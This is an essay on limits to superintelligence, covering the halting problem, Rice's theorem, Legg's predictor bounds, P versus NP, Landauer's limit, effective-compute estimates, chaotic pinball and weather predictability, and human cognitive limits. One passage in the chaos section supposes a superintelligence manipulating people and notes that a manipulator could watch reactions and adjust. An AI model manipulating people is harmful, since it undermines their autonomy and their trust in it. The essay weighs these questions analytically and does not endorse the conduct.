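The halting problem is to work out whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose a program H could. We could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program would stop if given its own text. If H outputs yes, D runs forever, and if H outputs no, D stops. When D is given its own text, H's output about D is wrong in either case, so H can't exist.

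If a program like H existed, it could settle a question mathematicians have wondered about since 1742, whether every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. It is easy to write a program that checks the even numbers in turn and stops if it finds an exception, and H could determine whether that program ever stops. Turing's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but a mathematician or an AI might still find a proof for this one.

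In 1953, Henry Rice extended the result to almost every question about what a program does. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the standard proof, which can be illustrated with chess. Suppose we had a tester that could tell whether any program plays good chess. To find out whether some program P stops, we could write a new program that runs P and then, if P finishes, plays good chess. The new program plays good chess only if P stops. The tester would therefore solve the halting problem, so it can't exist.

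This seems to threaten self-improvement, because an AI that rewrites itself needs to know whether the new version is better. Yampolskiy's *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* cites Rice's theorem as an obstacle for a system that searches arbitrary programs for an intelligent one. According to *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026), no general procedure can decide whether a candidate program is a strict improvement on the current one, because for any proposed test we can construct a candidate that defeats it. The candidate runs the test on itself, then performs badly if accepted and well if rejected.

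A self-improving system doesn't need a test that works on every program. Yampolskiy accepts that programs designed for a specific goal avoid the problem with Rice's theorem. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) describes how some programming languages already restrict what people can write so that software can guarantee certain properties before the program runs. The checks reject some good programs, but they accept none that lack those properties. An AI could likewise discard every new version that it couldn't verify and look for improvements among the rest.

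Rice's theorem doesn't apply to tests with a time limit. For example, we can find out whether a new chess program will beat the old one in at least 60 of 100 games, with a minute for each move, by having them play the games.

### Problems with no fastest program

In 1967, the computer scientist Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no fastest program. For any program that solves one of the problems he constructed, another program solves it vastly faster on all but a finite number of inputs. Where the first program takes a billion steps, the second might take 30. A third program improves on the second in the same way, and so on forever.

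Programs for these problems can get faster without limit, but a self-improving AI may be unable to take advantage of this. Each new program may be faster only on inputs above a certain size, and that size may keep growing, so the later programs may not help with the input we care about. Blum also proved in 1971 that no general procedure can turn a program for such a problem into one that is significantly faster on all but a finite number of inputs.

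A method of improvement can also stop working while large improvements are still possible. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) gives the example of a program that makes other programs faster. If we run it on its own code, it might get 20 percent faster the first time and 3 percent faster the second, and after a few more rounds it will gain nothing, even if far faster programs exist.

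### Powerful predictors have to be complex

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg asked whether a simple program could be good at predicting almost anything. The programs he studied read a sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next digit. A program learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg allowed the programs unlimited time, memory and data.

Every predictor fails on some sequence. If each digit of a sequence is chosen to be the one the predictor doesn't predict, the predictor will be wrong every time. The recipe for this sequence is only slightly longer than the predictor, because it is just the predictor plus an instruction to do the opposite. So a short predictor always fails on some sequence with a short recipe, and a predictor that can learn every sequence with a recipe of up to n bits must itself be at least about n bits long. Legg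 also showed that a predictor only slightly longer than this is enough.

Legg's theorem limits a program that improves itself in complete isolation, though it puts no ceiling on prediction in general, since longer programs can learn more sequences. Yampolskiy reports a proof by Matthew Mahoney that the complexity of such a program grows at most with the logarithm of the number of rounds of self-improvement. Anyone can recreate the thousandth version by running the first version for a thousand rounds, so describing the thousandth version takes only the first version and the number of rounds. By Legg's theorem, an isolated program therefore can't turn itself into a predictor that learns every sequence up to a complexity much greater than that of the original program.

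A system can escape this limit by taking in data from outside. The limit also may not matter much for the abilities we care about. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with little more than the rules of chess and a learning method, and became far stronger than any person by playing against itself. In principle, a short description of its starting program and the random numbers it used would be enough to recreate the final version. Legg's own analysis supports this, since the sequences that only complex predictors can learn are also practically impossible to compute.

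Legg also showed that once n passes a certain threshold, nobody can prove of any particular program that it learns every sequence with a recipe of up to n bits, even though such programs exist. If someone could, a short program could search through all possible proofs until it found such a proof, then print the predictor it was about. That short program would be a short description of the predictor, but we have just seen that a predictor this powerful can't have one. Legg estimated the threshold at around 1,000 bits, about the information in 125 characters of text.

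He concluded that beyond some point, researchers would have to develop very general predictors mainly by experiment. So the limit is on what designers can prove about a system, which may still work well.

### Hard problems and hard cases

A program that solves a problem in theory may still take longer than the age of the universe. Computer scientists use P for the class of problems that a program can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a program can check that quickly. For example, checking a completed sudoku is much easier than solving one. Most experts believe that some problems in NP are not in P, but nobody has proved it.

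The best-known example is the travelling-salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. If P and NP are different, no program can solve every case exactly in time that grows only as a fixed power of the number of cities. Yampolskiy infers that some classes of problems "will always remain only approximately solvable", and that better solutions will come from more hardware rather than higher intelligence.

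The traveling salesman problem can sometimes be solved without comparing every route. In 1954, George Dantzig, Ray Fulkerson and Selmer Johnson found the shortest route through 49 American cities by hand. There are about 6 × 10⁶⁰ possible routes, too many for any amount of hardware to compare. They solved an easier version of the problem, with looser rules about what counts as a route. The best answer to the easier version can't be longer than the best real route, so it gave them a minimum length. They tightened the rules little by little, which raised the minimum, until it equaled the length of a real route, which therefore had to be the shortest.

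By 2006, researchers had used a much more elaborate form of this idea to find the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip. The number of possible routes has more than 386,000 digits. Even a superintelligence could not find a shorter route. For a list of nearly two million towns and cities worldwide, the best known route is less than 0.05 percent longer than the shortest possible.

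All this is consistent with P and NP being different, because that would rule out only a program that is fast in every case. Real maps and chips may have structure that a program can exploit. *From AGI to ASI* notes that many computational limits apply to the worst case, while approximate solutions do well in practice. The theory also describes how running times grow as problems get larger, so we can learn little from it about a problem of one particular size. Even a proof that P equals NP might be useless in practice if the resulting program needed n¹⁰⁰ steps for a problem of size n.

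Some problems also seem to be hard in typical cases. Modern encryption depends on this, because users need to be confident that nobody can work out a randomly chosen key. But even if P and NP are different, it doesn't follow that typical cases are hard, so anyone who claims that a superintelligence couldn't break a certain code needs evidence about that code.

### What a shared limit doesn't show

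No mind can solve the halting problem, but because this limit applies to humans and machines alike, it gives no information about how far beyond ours a mind could be. Similarly, nobody can construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a compass and an unmarked ruler. That limit applied to the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss as much as it does to a five-year-old, even though Gauss was far better at mathematics.

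Yampolskiy offers a proof that goes wrong in a related way. Suppose a program can't solve some problem, and it then rewrites itself into one that can. He argues that the rewriting was part of solving the problem, so the original program could solve it all along, which is a contradiction. He concludes that no program can intentionally improve itself in this way. But if "can solve" includes anything a program could do after rewriting itself, the proof shows at most that the original program could acquire the improved program's abilities. The same reasoning would imply that education never makes anyone more capable, because a child who will one day learn calculus can already do it.

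Other people have used these theorems to argue that humans have an advantage. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) proves that an accurate, trusted AI system can't match human reasoning on every case of the halting problem. Roughly, an accurate system never gives a wrong answer, though it may decline to answer, and a trusted system is one that people assume is accurate. Suppose a program asks the AI whether the program itself will stop, then does the opposite of what the AI predicts, or stops if the AI declines to answer. An accurate AI has to decline. A person who trusts the AI can work this out and correctly conclude that the program will stop.

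The person succeeds only because the program is aimed at the AI. A different AI could give the right answer just as easily, and we could aim a similar puzzle at the person. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem shows minds are not machines, and C. H. Whiteley replied with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it, but this doesn't make them better reasoners than Lucas.

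We can use a theorem to work out how much a superintelligence could improve on human methods if we also know how close those methods come to the theorem's limit. Any method that sorts a list by comparing two items at a time needs at least 18.4 million comparisons, in the worst case, to sort a million items. Merge sort, which John von Neumann devised in 1945, never needs more than 19 million. A superintelligence that sorted by comparing pairs could therefore reduce the worst-case number by only about 3 percent. It might do better with a method that doesn't compare items, such as putting numbers into bins according to their digits, which some ordinary programs already do.

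## Physical limits on computation and prediction

Any superintelligence would run on a machine that uses energy and gives off heat. The superintelligence would also have to measure the world before it could predict what will happen. Physics limits both computing and measuring. The laws of physics are less certain than theorems, but they let us estimate how far today's computers are from what is possible.

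### The heat from erasing a bit

In 1961, the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a computer can't erase information without producing heat. A bit of memory holds either a 0 or a 1. To erase it, the computer sets it to 0 whatever it held before, so two possible states become one. As far as we know, the laws of physics never merge two states of the world completely, so some trace of the old value must survive elsewhere. It ends up in the random motion of nearby atoms, which is heat. The minimum heat per bit is

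k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature this comes to about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One joule, roughly the energy it takes to lift an apple by a meter, is therefore enough for about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures.

To turn this into a limit on computing, we need to know how many bits a useful operation erases. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Forethought, 2025), a self-described rough research note by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, estimates this for the floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and puts out 8, so the operation loses at least 8 bits. The paper allows a little more for intermediate results and rounds the total to 10, which gives a limit of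 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Today's chips manage about 10¹³, which leaves room for a 3-million-fold improvement, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

The number of erasures per joule is firm, but ten erasures per operation is optimistic. A textbook circuit for multiplying two 8-bit numbers has about 300 logic gates. If each gate erased one bit, there would be room for about 5 orders of magnitude of improvement instead of 6.5. The LessWrong page *The next AI winter will be due to energy costs* uses about a million erasures per operation, based on how many transistors switch in current hardware. At that rate, the limit would be only about 30 times better than Forethought's figure for today's chips. But Landauer's argument doesn't require a million erasures, a figure that reflects how engineers build circuits now.

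Engineers may also run out of ways to improve ordinary chips long before they reach Landauer's limit. Forethought cites an estimate that the current way of making chips has room for a 200-fold improvement, a little over 2 orders of magnitude.

The human brain isn't close to the limit either. Forethought estimates that a person's brain does about 10²⁴ operations while they grow up and learn. Spread over 30 years, that is about 10¹⁵ per second. Since a brain runs on about 20 watts, it does about 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule, roughly 1/600,000 of the limit of 3 × 10¹⁹. Estimates of the brain's computation are very uncertain, but this one would have to be too low by a factor of several hundred thousand for the brain to be at the limit.

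Landauer's limit is distant, but it still rules some things out. One common kind of encryption uses 256-bit keys, which have about 10⁷⁷ possible values. A computer that erased only one bit for each key it tried could try about 4 × 10⁵⁴ keys with all the energy the sun gives off in a year, so trying every key would take more than 10²² years. A superintelligence might still find a flaw in the encryption, steal the key, or use a computer that doesn't erase anything.

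### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. An AND gate takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. If the output is 0, any of three pairs of inputs could have produced it, and we can't tell which. A NOT gate loses no information, because it turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so we can always work out the input from the output.

Engineers can make any operation reversible by keeping enough of the input alongside the output. But the saved data accumulates, and freeing that memory would mean erasing it. In 1973, Landauer's colleague Charles Bennett published a solution. The computer runs the calculation forward, copies the answer, and then runs the calculation backward, which returns the rest of its memory to the starting state without erasing it. This takes about twice as many steps and can require much more memory.

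A reversible computer would still need energy to flip its switches, but it could recover most of that energy, much as an electric car does when it brakes. This is consistent with Landauer's limit because, as *Bits per Joule* explains, the limit concerns the heat a computer gives off, not the energy it draws. The computer could recover more energy by running more slowly. It would still give off some heat, because its parts would sometimes make errors, and correcting an error means erasing the record of it.

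Forethought leaves open whether reversible computing will work in practice. If it does, the ceiling of 6.5 orders of magnitude applies only to computers that erase information. Reversible computers would still have limits. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a kilogram of matter could do at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, even if it turned all its mass into energy for computing. A modern AI chip does roughly 10¹⁵ per second.

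### Adding up the room for improvement

AI can improve through more efficient software as well as better chips. Forethought measures all such gains in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. If a new algorithm lets a company train an equally good model with a tenth of the computing power, effective compute rises tenfold, just as it would if the company had ten times as many chips.

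Energy limits the number of chips. Forethought estimates that AI uses 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity. This share could perhaps grow a hundredfold, and solar power on Earth could increase the energy available to the economy about 3,000-fold. Together, these would increase the energy available for AI by a factor of 300,000, or about 5 orders of magnitude. Capturing all the sun's light in space would add another 9 orders of magnitude.

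Forethought estimates that software improvements alone could raise effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude, with a range of 9 to 15. Better chips would bring the total to 18, and building more of them would bring it to 23 with energy captured on Earth or 32 with all the sun's energy. These totals don't account for shortages, regulation or anything else people might do to slow progress.

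We also can't infer from these limits how intelligent the resulting systems would be. Nobody knows how much 32 orders of magnitude more effective compute would improve a system's ability to cure diseases or win arguments.

### Where the software figure comes from

The estimate for chip production is based on known quantities such as the sun's output. The software estimate depends much less on physics because it is based on a comparison with the human brain.

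Forethought compares the 10²⁴ operations of human lifetime learning with the 10²⁹ it projected for training a hypothetical GPT-6. It made this projection well before OpenAI released a model called GPT-6, assuming that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If each computation in the model's training were as useful as one of the brain's, people would learn about 100,000 times (5 orders of magnitude) more efficiently than the model.

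The other 4 to 10 orders of magnitude come from ways software might learn more efficiently than people do. People spend little of their lives in focused study, and an AI could have better material to learn from. Evolution also searched blindly for brain designs, which had to satisfy biological constraints. Davidson and Houlden (2025) give these figures in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* and call this part of their work "a massive remaining uncertainty". Their own range for the improvement still possible once AI can fully automate AI research is wider, at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. They equate this with 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate, since effective compute for training has been growing about tenfold a year.

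Replacing the projected GPT-6 with an existing model shows how much depends on it. The largest training run with a published estimate from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Grok 4 already held that position in September 2025, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025). Developers often keep these numbers secret, and others have probably trained larger models since. A LessWrong post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, gives guesses of 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations for the largest models of 2026 and 2 × 10²⁸ for those of 2028.

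The table keeps Forethought's other assumptions: human learning takes 10²⁴ operations, each model's computations are as useful as a brain's, and software could become 4 to 10 orders of magnitude more efficient than human learning.

| Model | Training operations | Orders of magnitude above human learning | Total room for better software | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected GPT-6 (Forethought) | 10²⁹ | 5 | 9 to 15 | 12 |
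| Guess for 2028 (*Model size scaling in 2023-2031*) | 2 × 10²⁸ | 4.3 | 8.3 to 14.3 | 11.3 |
| Guess for 2026 (*Model size scaling in 2023-2031*) | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 3.1 | 7.1 to 13.1 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4 (Epoch AI) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2.7 | 6.7 to 12.7 | 9.7 |

Starting from Grok 4 lowers the estimate by 2.3 orders of magnitude, a factor of 200, but the second assumption is doubtful for Grok 4. If a model is less capable than a person, it learned even less efficiently than the comparison of training runs suggests, and the room for improvement is larger. Errors in the training estimates matter less. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* marks its estimate for Claude Opus 4 as speculative and gives a range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a fourfold difference, or 0.6 orders of magnitude.

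The ceiling is 4 to 10 orders of magnitude beyond human learning in every row, and only the starting point changes. Taken literally, this means that the best possible software could learn what a person learns with 10¹⁴ to 10²⁰ operations. A chip that does 10¹⁵ operations per second would need a tenth of a second for the smaller number and about a day for the larger. With today's methods, 10¹⁴ operations are enough to train a network with 4 million parameters on about 4 million words, or a few dozen books, and such a network would be far less capable than an adult. Better methods might change this, or the largest gains might be available only in large training runs. But the most optimistic end of the range needs more support than a list of the brain's shortcomings.

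If the estimate of about 10²⁴ operations is right, the brain is proof that a physical system can learn what people learn with that much computation, so software should be able to be at least as efficient. How much more efficient it could be depends on algorithms that nobody has discovered, and Popper's objection to predicting future knowledge applies to any exact answer.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

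Even a machine that reached all these limits could not predict some things. In 1814, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the position of everything in the universe and all the forces acting on it, and so knew the future and the past with certainty. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), written for the research group AI Impacts, argues that no real system could do this, because even a superintelligence with as much computing power and memory as the laws of physics allow would have imperfect measurements. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially until the prediction is useless.

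Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, considers a pinball table with three round disks set in a triangle near the top. Each has a radius R of 2 centimeters, and the gap L between any two is 5 centimeters. The ball rolls without friction and loses no speed when it bounces. The player tries to keep it bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

Suppose we know the ball's path only to within a small distance d. Because the disk is curved, two paths that are d apart hit it where the surface faces in slightly different directions. The difference in angle is at least d/R, and the bounce doubles it. By the time the ball has crossed the gap to the next disk, the two paths are at least

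2 × L × d / R

apart. With Heninger's numbers this is 5d, so the error grows at least fivefold with every bounce. If it starts at 10⁻¹⁰ meters, about the width of an atom, it will be 5¹² or 244 million times larger after 12 bounces. That is 2.4 centimeters, more than the radius of a disk, so we can no longer tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it.

Better measurements help surprisingly little. A camera that locates the ball to within a tenth of a millimeter lets us predict three or four bounces. Measuring a million times more precisely, down to the width of an atom, would add fewer than nine bounces, because the error grows fivefold with each bounce and reaches a million times its original size after about 8.6. More computing power wouldn't help, since the calculation is simple geometry.

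Heninger thinks atomic precision is the best anyone could achieve. Under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, the more exactly we fix the ball's position, the less exactly we can fix its speed. But for something as heavy as a pinball, this principle allows much greater precision than he suggests. Gravitational-wave detectors can measure 40-kilogram mirrors moving by far less than the width of an atomic nucleus. For an 80-gram ball rolling at a meter per second, the uncertainty principle would allow a starting error about ten million times smaller than an atom. Yet this would raise the number of predictable bounces by only about ten, from 12 to 22. Because errors grow exponentially, even a large mistake about the best possible measurement has relatively little effect on the estimate of where prediction fails.

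Treating the ball as a quantum object doesn't help predict its path either. Quantum mechanics gives only the probability of finding the ball in each place, which is calculated from its wave function. Heninger explains that the wave function spreads out at the same rate as the error in the classical prediction, so the ball could soon be almost anywhere on the table.

### Getting around chaos

Players can win at pinball without being able to predict the ball's path far ahead. Professional players avoid the disks when they can. They catch the ball on a flipper, then aim for a ramp that scores well and returns the ball to them. Heninger's limit also assumes that the player can't do anything after launching the ball. In 1990, the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed that small, well-timed nudges can keep a chaotic system on a regular path. A player who could move the disks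 slightly, and who measured the ball's position after each bounce, would need to predict only one bounce ahead.

Heninger and Johnson accept that much about chaos is predictable. In simple chaotic systems, we can forecast how often something will happen without knowing when, and a superintelligence might be better at this. More complicated systems can change their typical behavior in unpredictable ways, so even their statistics are hard to forecast. Some patterns may remain, and a superintelligence might find ones that people have missed.

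Heninger and Johnson apply the argument to the human brain, where single neurons and small networks are chaotic in some conditions but not in others. It is partly an open question whether tiny uncertainties in neurons grow large enough to affect what a person does. Heninger and Johnson think it likely that chaos makes some important aspects of human behavior impossible to predict, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to manipulate people. This inference is weaker than the one about pinball. A manipulator can watch how someone reacts and adjust, much as the player can measure the ball again. They haven't calculated a limit on predicting brains as Heninger did for the three disks, and nobody has derived one from physics for elections or the course of a person's life.

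### How far ahead can anyone forecast the weather?

Weather is the classic example of chaos. Heninger and Johnson wrote in 2023 that after about ten days, simulations of the atmosphere predict the weather less accurately than a guess based on past weather in the same place. This was a practical limit on the simulations of the time. Meteorologists usually put the physical limit, beyond which even the best possible forecaster would fail, at about two weeks.

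The two-week limit on weather forecasts began as an extrapolation. In 1966, Jule Charney and his colleagues reported that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* traces how this estimate led to the limit, and suggests that longer forecasts may be possible.

In 1969, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz gave a theoretical reason to expect a firm limit on weather forecasting. In pinball, each fivefold improvement in measurement lets us predict one more bounce, however precise the measurement already is. In the atmosphere, small disturbances grow faster than large ones, because a gust of wind changes within seconds while a storm system takes days. Each improvement therefore extends the forecast by less than the last. If halving the error added a day, and halving it again added half a day, and so on, then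 even perfect measurements would add only two days. Researchers sometimes call this limit the "real butterfly effect", to distinguish it from ordinary chaos.

More recent estimates are close to two weeks or somewhat longer. Lab Manager's *Predictability Limit* reports on a Penn State study that found daily forecasts were reliable for nine or ten days and that new technology could add four or five more. Other researchers ran detailed simulations twice from nearly identical starting points and found that errors stopped growing after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

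Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged the two-week limit using GraphCast, a weather model that Google DeepMind trained on decades of past weather. They ran forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020. For each one, they compared the forecast with the actual weather, worked out which small changes to the starting conditions would have improved the forecast, and repeated this many times. These adjustments were about as large as typical errors in our knowledge of the atmosphere, and they reduced the error at ten days by 86 percent on average and by at least 77 percent in every case. When the researchers adjusted a set of 61 forecasts over 32 days, the forecasts remained useful by a common standard for 27.5 days and kept some skill for 33 days.

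Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the right starting conditions required knowing the weather that followed. Vonich and Hakim claim only that such starting conditions exist. This would be trivial in pinball, where the ball's true starting position leads to its true path, but it would be a real discovery for the atmosphere because GraphCast is so coarse. Its grid cells are about 100 kilometers wide, so it leaves out the small disturbances that Lorenz thought would ruin any forecast within two weeks. If Lorenz was right, no starting conditions in GraphCast should match the real weather for a month.

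But the adjustments might instead have been compensating for GraphCast's own faults. To test this, Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting conditions to a different AI model, Pangu-Weather. Its error after four days fell by 21 percent, compared with 62 percent for GraphCast. Pangu-Weather can't use all the information in the adjustments, which explains some of the difference, but much of the improvement seems to have been specific to GraphCast.

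In a later experiment, reported in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), Vonich and Hakim left the starting conditions alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, separately for each forecast. This reduced the error over ten days by 76 percent, compared with 79 percent from adjusting the starting conditions. A good match therefore doesn't show whether the adjustments corrected the starting conditions, corrected the model or merely fitted it to one stretch of weather. When they then accepted only changes to the starting conditions that also improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts, those changes on their own reduced GraphCast's error by only 31 percent. Vonich and Hakim now say that their work "raises uncertainty" about reading the 30-day result as evidence of a longer physical limit.

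AI models may also be poor tools for testing the butterfly effect, because they don't reproduce it. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) found that four recent models struggled to capture the rapid early growth of very small errors. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace this to training data that leave out small, fast changes in the atmosphere. They compared versions of Pangu-Weather with different time steps. With 24-hour steps, forecasts were useful for 9.3 days and small errors grew slowly. With one-hour steps, forecasts were useful for only 2 days and small errors grew much faster, somewhat as they do in physics-based simulations. The 24-hour version had apparently learned the average effect of small disturbances without the errors they cause.

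Vonich and Hakim can reasonably reply that they compared GraphCast with records of the real atmosphere, where small disturbances do exist. If the match is genuine, those disturbances may matter less to large weather systems than Lorenz thought. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) offers mathematical support. It argues that the 14-day limit applies to the complete state of the atmosphere and that large, slow patterns remain predictable for longer. But its proof sketch covers only errors within those patterns and seems to leave out errors that spread into them from smaller scales, which is the process in dispute.

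The 2025 result did not extend the practical limit, because the method requires information about the future. It suggested that the physical limit might be longer than two weeks but did not establish this, and the follow-up has weakened the evidence. Skillful forecasts made 20 or 30 days in advance would be much stronger evidence. *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (2026) still describes two weeks as the long-standing view, with predictability falling rapidly after about ten days.

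A superintelligence might therefore add only a few days to day-to-day weather forecasts, which are already useful nine or ten days ahead, unless the two-week estimate is badly wrong. Computing has far more room to improve, but even Forethought's full 32 orders of magnitude of effective compute would barely help the pinball player. If every tenfold increase somehow made measurements ten times more precise, the player could predict about 46 more bounces, except that the uncertainty principle would limit the gain to about ten.

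## What limits human cognition, and which causes a machine would share

Some tasks are beyond people because a theorem or a law of physics makes them impossible. Many other human limits exist because people think slowly, can keep only a few things in mind at once, and die after a few decades of work. A machine would share a human limit only if it shared the cause, so we need to look at each cause separately.

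| Cause | Typical figure for people | Would a machine share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Slow neurons | A few hundred signals per second at most, traveling at up to about 120 meters per second | No. Transistors switch billions of times per second, and signals in optical fiber travel at about 200 million meters per second |
| Skull size and energy | A brain of about 1.4 liters that runs on 20 watts | No, although computers need energy too |
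| Working memory | About four items at once | Partly |
| Lifespan and training | About ten years to master a field and forty to use it | No, because a trained system can be copied |
| Slow communication | About 39 bits per second in speech | Mostly not |
| Sparse data | 60 US presidential elections since 1788 | Largely yes |

### Speed, size and energy

Kaj Sotala, then a researcher at the Foundational Research Institute, studied what human limits imply for AI in a 2016 draft, *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (revised and published in Physica Scripta in 2017). The draft lists several constraints on the brain that have nothing to do with how useful more intelligence would be. The birth canal limits the size of a baby's head, brain tissue uses a lot of energy, and neurons are slow and somewhat unreliable. Larger brains also have to devote a larger share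 of their volume to wiring.

The size of a birth canal doesn't limit computers, but wiring does, because moving data between chips takes time and energy. The wiring problem is much less severe for computers than for brains because their signals are faster. A signal in one of the brain's fastest fibers takes about 1.5 milliseconds to travel 15 centimeters, roughly the length of a brain. Light in an optical fiber travels 300 kilometers in that time, so a computer that wide could pass signals from one end to the other as quickly as a brain does.

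Fast parts don't guarantee fast thinking. Transistors switch millions of times faster than neurons fire, but a large language model may do hundreds of billions of calculations for each word it writes. These models typically write tens of words per second, perhaps 20 times as fast as a person speaks.

Energy also limits a computer much less than it limits a brain. A data center that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as 5 million brains. By Forethought's estimates, today's chips do about a fifth as many operations per joule as the brain, so the data center would do as many operations as a million brains. This doesn't mean it would be a million times as intelligent. Elephants have brains about three times as large as ours. Among people, according to a review that Sotala's revised paper cites, brain size correlates at only about 0.4 with general mental ability, which means it accounts for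 about 16 percent of the differences between people in that ability.

How the brain is organized must therefore matter a great deal. Sotala cites an argument by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that if intelligence depended only on brain size, the evolution from chimpanzees to humans would have taken much less time, because brain size can evolve quickly. Yudkowsky also points out that the human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, so large gains in ability don't always need vastly more hardware. If machines lack some crucial way of organizing thought, more chips may not make up for it.

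### Memory, training and communication

We use working memory to keep a phone number in mind while looking for a pen. It also limits how well we can imagine what will happen next. The psychologist Gary Klein found that people's mental simulations usually involve about three causes and six steps. Computer models of the climate or the economy can have thousands of variables.

Working memory depends on more than storage capacity, though. Sotala points out that adding memory to a computer simulating a human brain wouldn't give the simulated person a better working memory. Some psychologists think that differences in working memory partly reflect how well people separate relevant from irrelevant information. A machine could store a whole library and still have trouble picking out the few facts that matter. It would then share part of the human limit, for much the same reason.

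Machines don't share the limits that come from a short life. A surgeon may train for more than ten years, and when she retires, her successor has to repeat the training. Developers can make as many copies of a trained AI system as they have computers to run. Training can also take less time. Sotala compares the Go program AlphaGo, whose versions trained for perhaps a year in total, with Lee Sedol, the champion it beat in 2016, who had been a professional since 1995.

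People are also slow to share what they know. In 2019, the linguist Christophe Coupé and his colleagues compared 17 languages and found that speakers of each conveyed about 39 bits of information per second. An ordinary high-speed network link carries 10 billion bits per second, though the extra speed only helps if the receiver can use the data. Two copies of the same neural network can exchange their internal data directly, but networks with different designs may have to use ordinary language, as people do.

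### Learning from too little data

Machines do share the problem of sparse data. The psychologist James Shanteau compared professions in which experts perform well, such as weather forecasting and accounting, with ones in which they perform badly, such as clinical psychology and stockbroking. Sotala attributes much of the difference to feedback. Weather forecasters answer the same kind of question every day and soon find out whether they were right. Intelligence analysts may face a new kind of question each time and never learn the answer. An AI doing the analyst's job would lack the same feedback.

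Even a perfect reasoner needs a minimum amount of data. To tell whether a coin is fair or lands heads 51 percent of the time, with a 5 percent chance of error either way, we need about 27,000 tosses. A superintelligence that could only watch the tosses would need just as many, because it would have the same evidence as a competent statistician.

Few real tasks are this simple, so we usually don't know the minimum. Current AI systems seem to be well above it. Meta trained its Llama 3 language models on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. By common estimates, a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, so the models' training data was roughly 100,000 times as large. This comparison overstates the gap a little, because children also learn from what they see and touch, and evolution gave their brains a head start. Still, children show that a system can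 learn a language from far fewer words than today's models use.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the need for real-world experience will keep AI progress slow in many important areas. They compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, which could play millions of chess games against itself in a few hours. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because developers had to collect experience on real roads, where mistakes can kill people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays when AI has to learn from drug trials or changes in economic policy.

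The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some drive passably after ten or twenty hours, so if there is a universal limit on how fast driving can be learned, it must be very high. It argues that self-driving cars took decades because the software learned inefficiently, and that future AI may learn more from each hour on the road. It also argues that ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of conversations a day, so even a system that learned less from each one than a person would might learn a lot about people.

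The teenager's twenty hours are a little misleading, because by the age of 16 a person has already spent more than 80,000 waking hours learning how objects move and how other people behave. A machine would need to learn this only once, and its copies could start with that knowledge. I think the AI Futures Project is right that nothing in the driving example limits learning to the human level.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger point about safety, because it can take much longer to show that a system is safe than to teach it the skill. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. If cars cause r deaths per mile on average, the chance of driving n miles without a death is about

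e^(−r × n)

American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, cars would have to drive 275 million miles before the chance of having no deaths fell to 5 percent. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A smarter driver wouldn't shorten this test, although better simulations or data on near misses might let regulators rely on a different one.

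### What research on experts suggests about headroom

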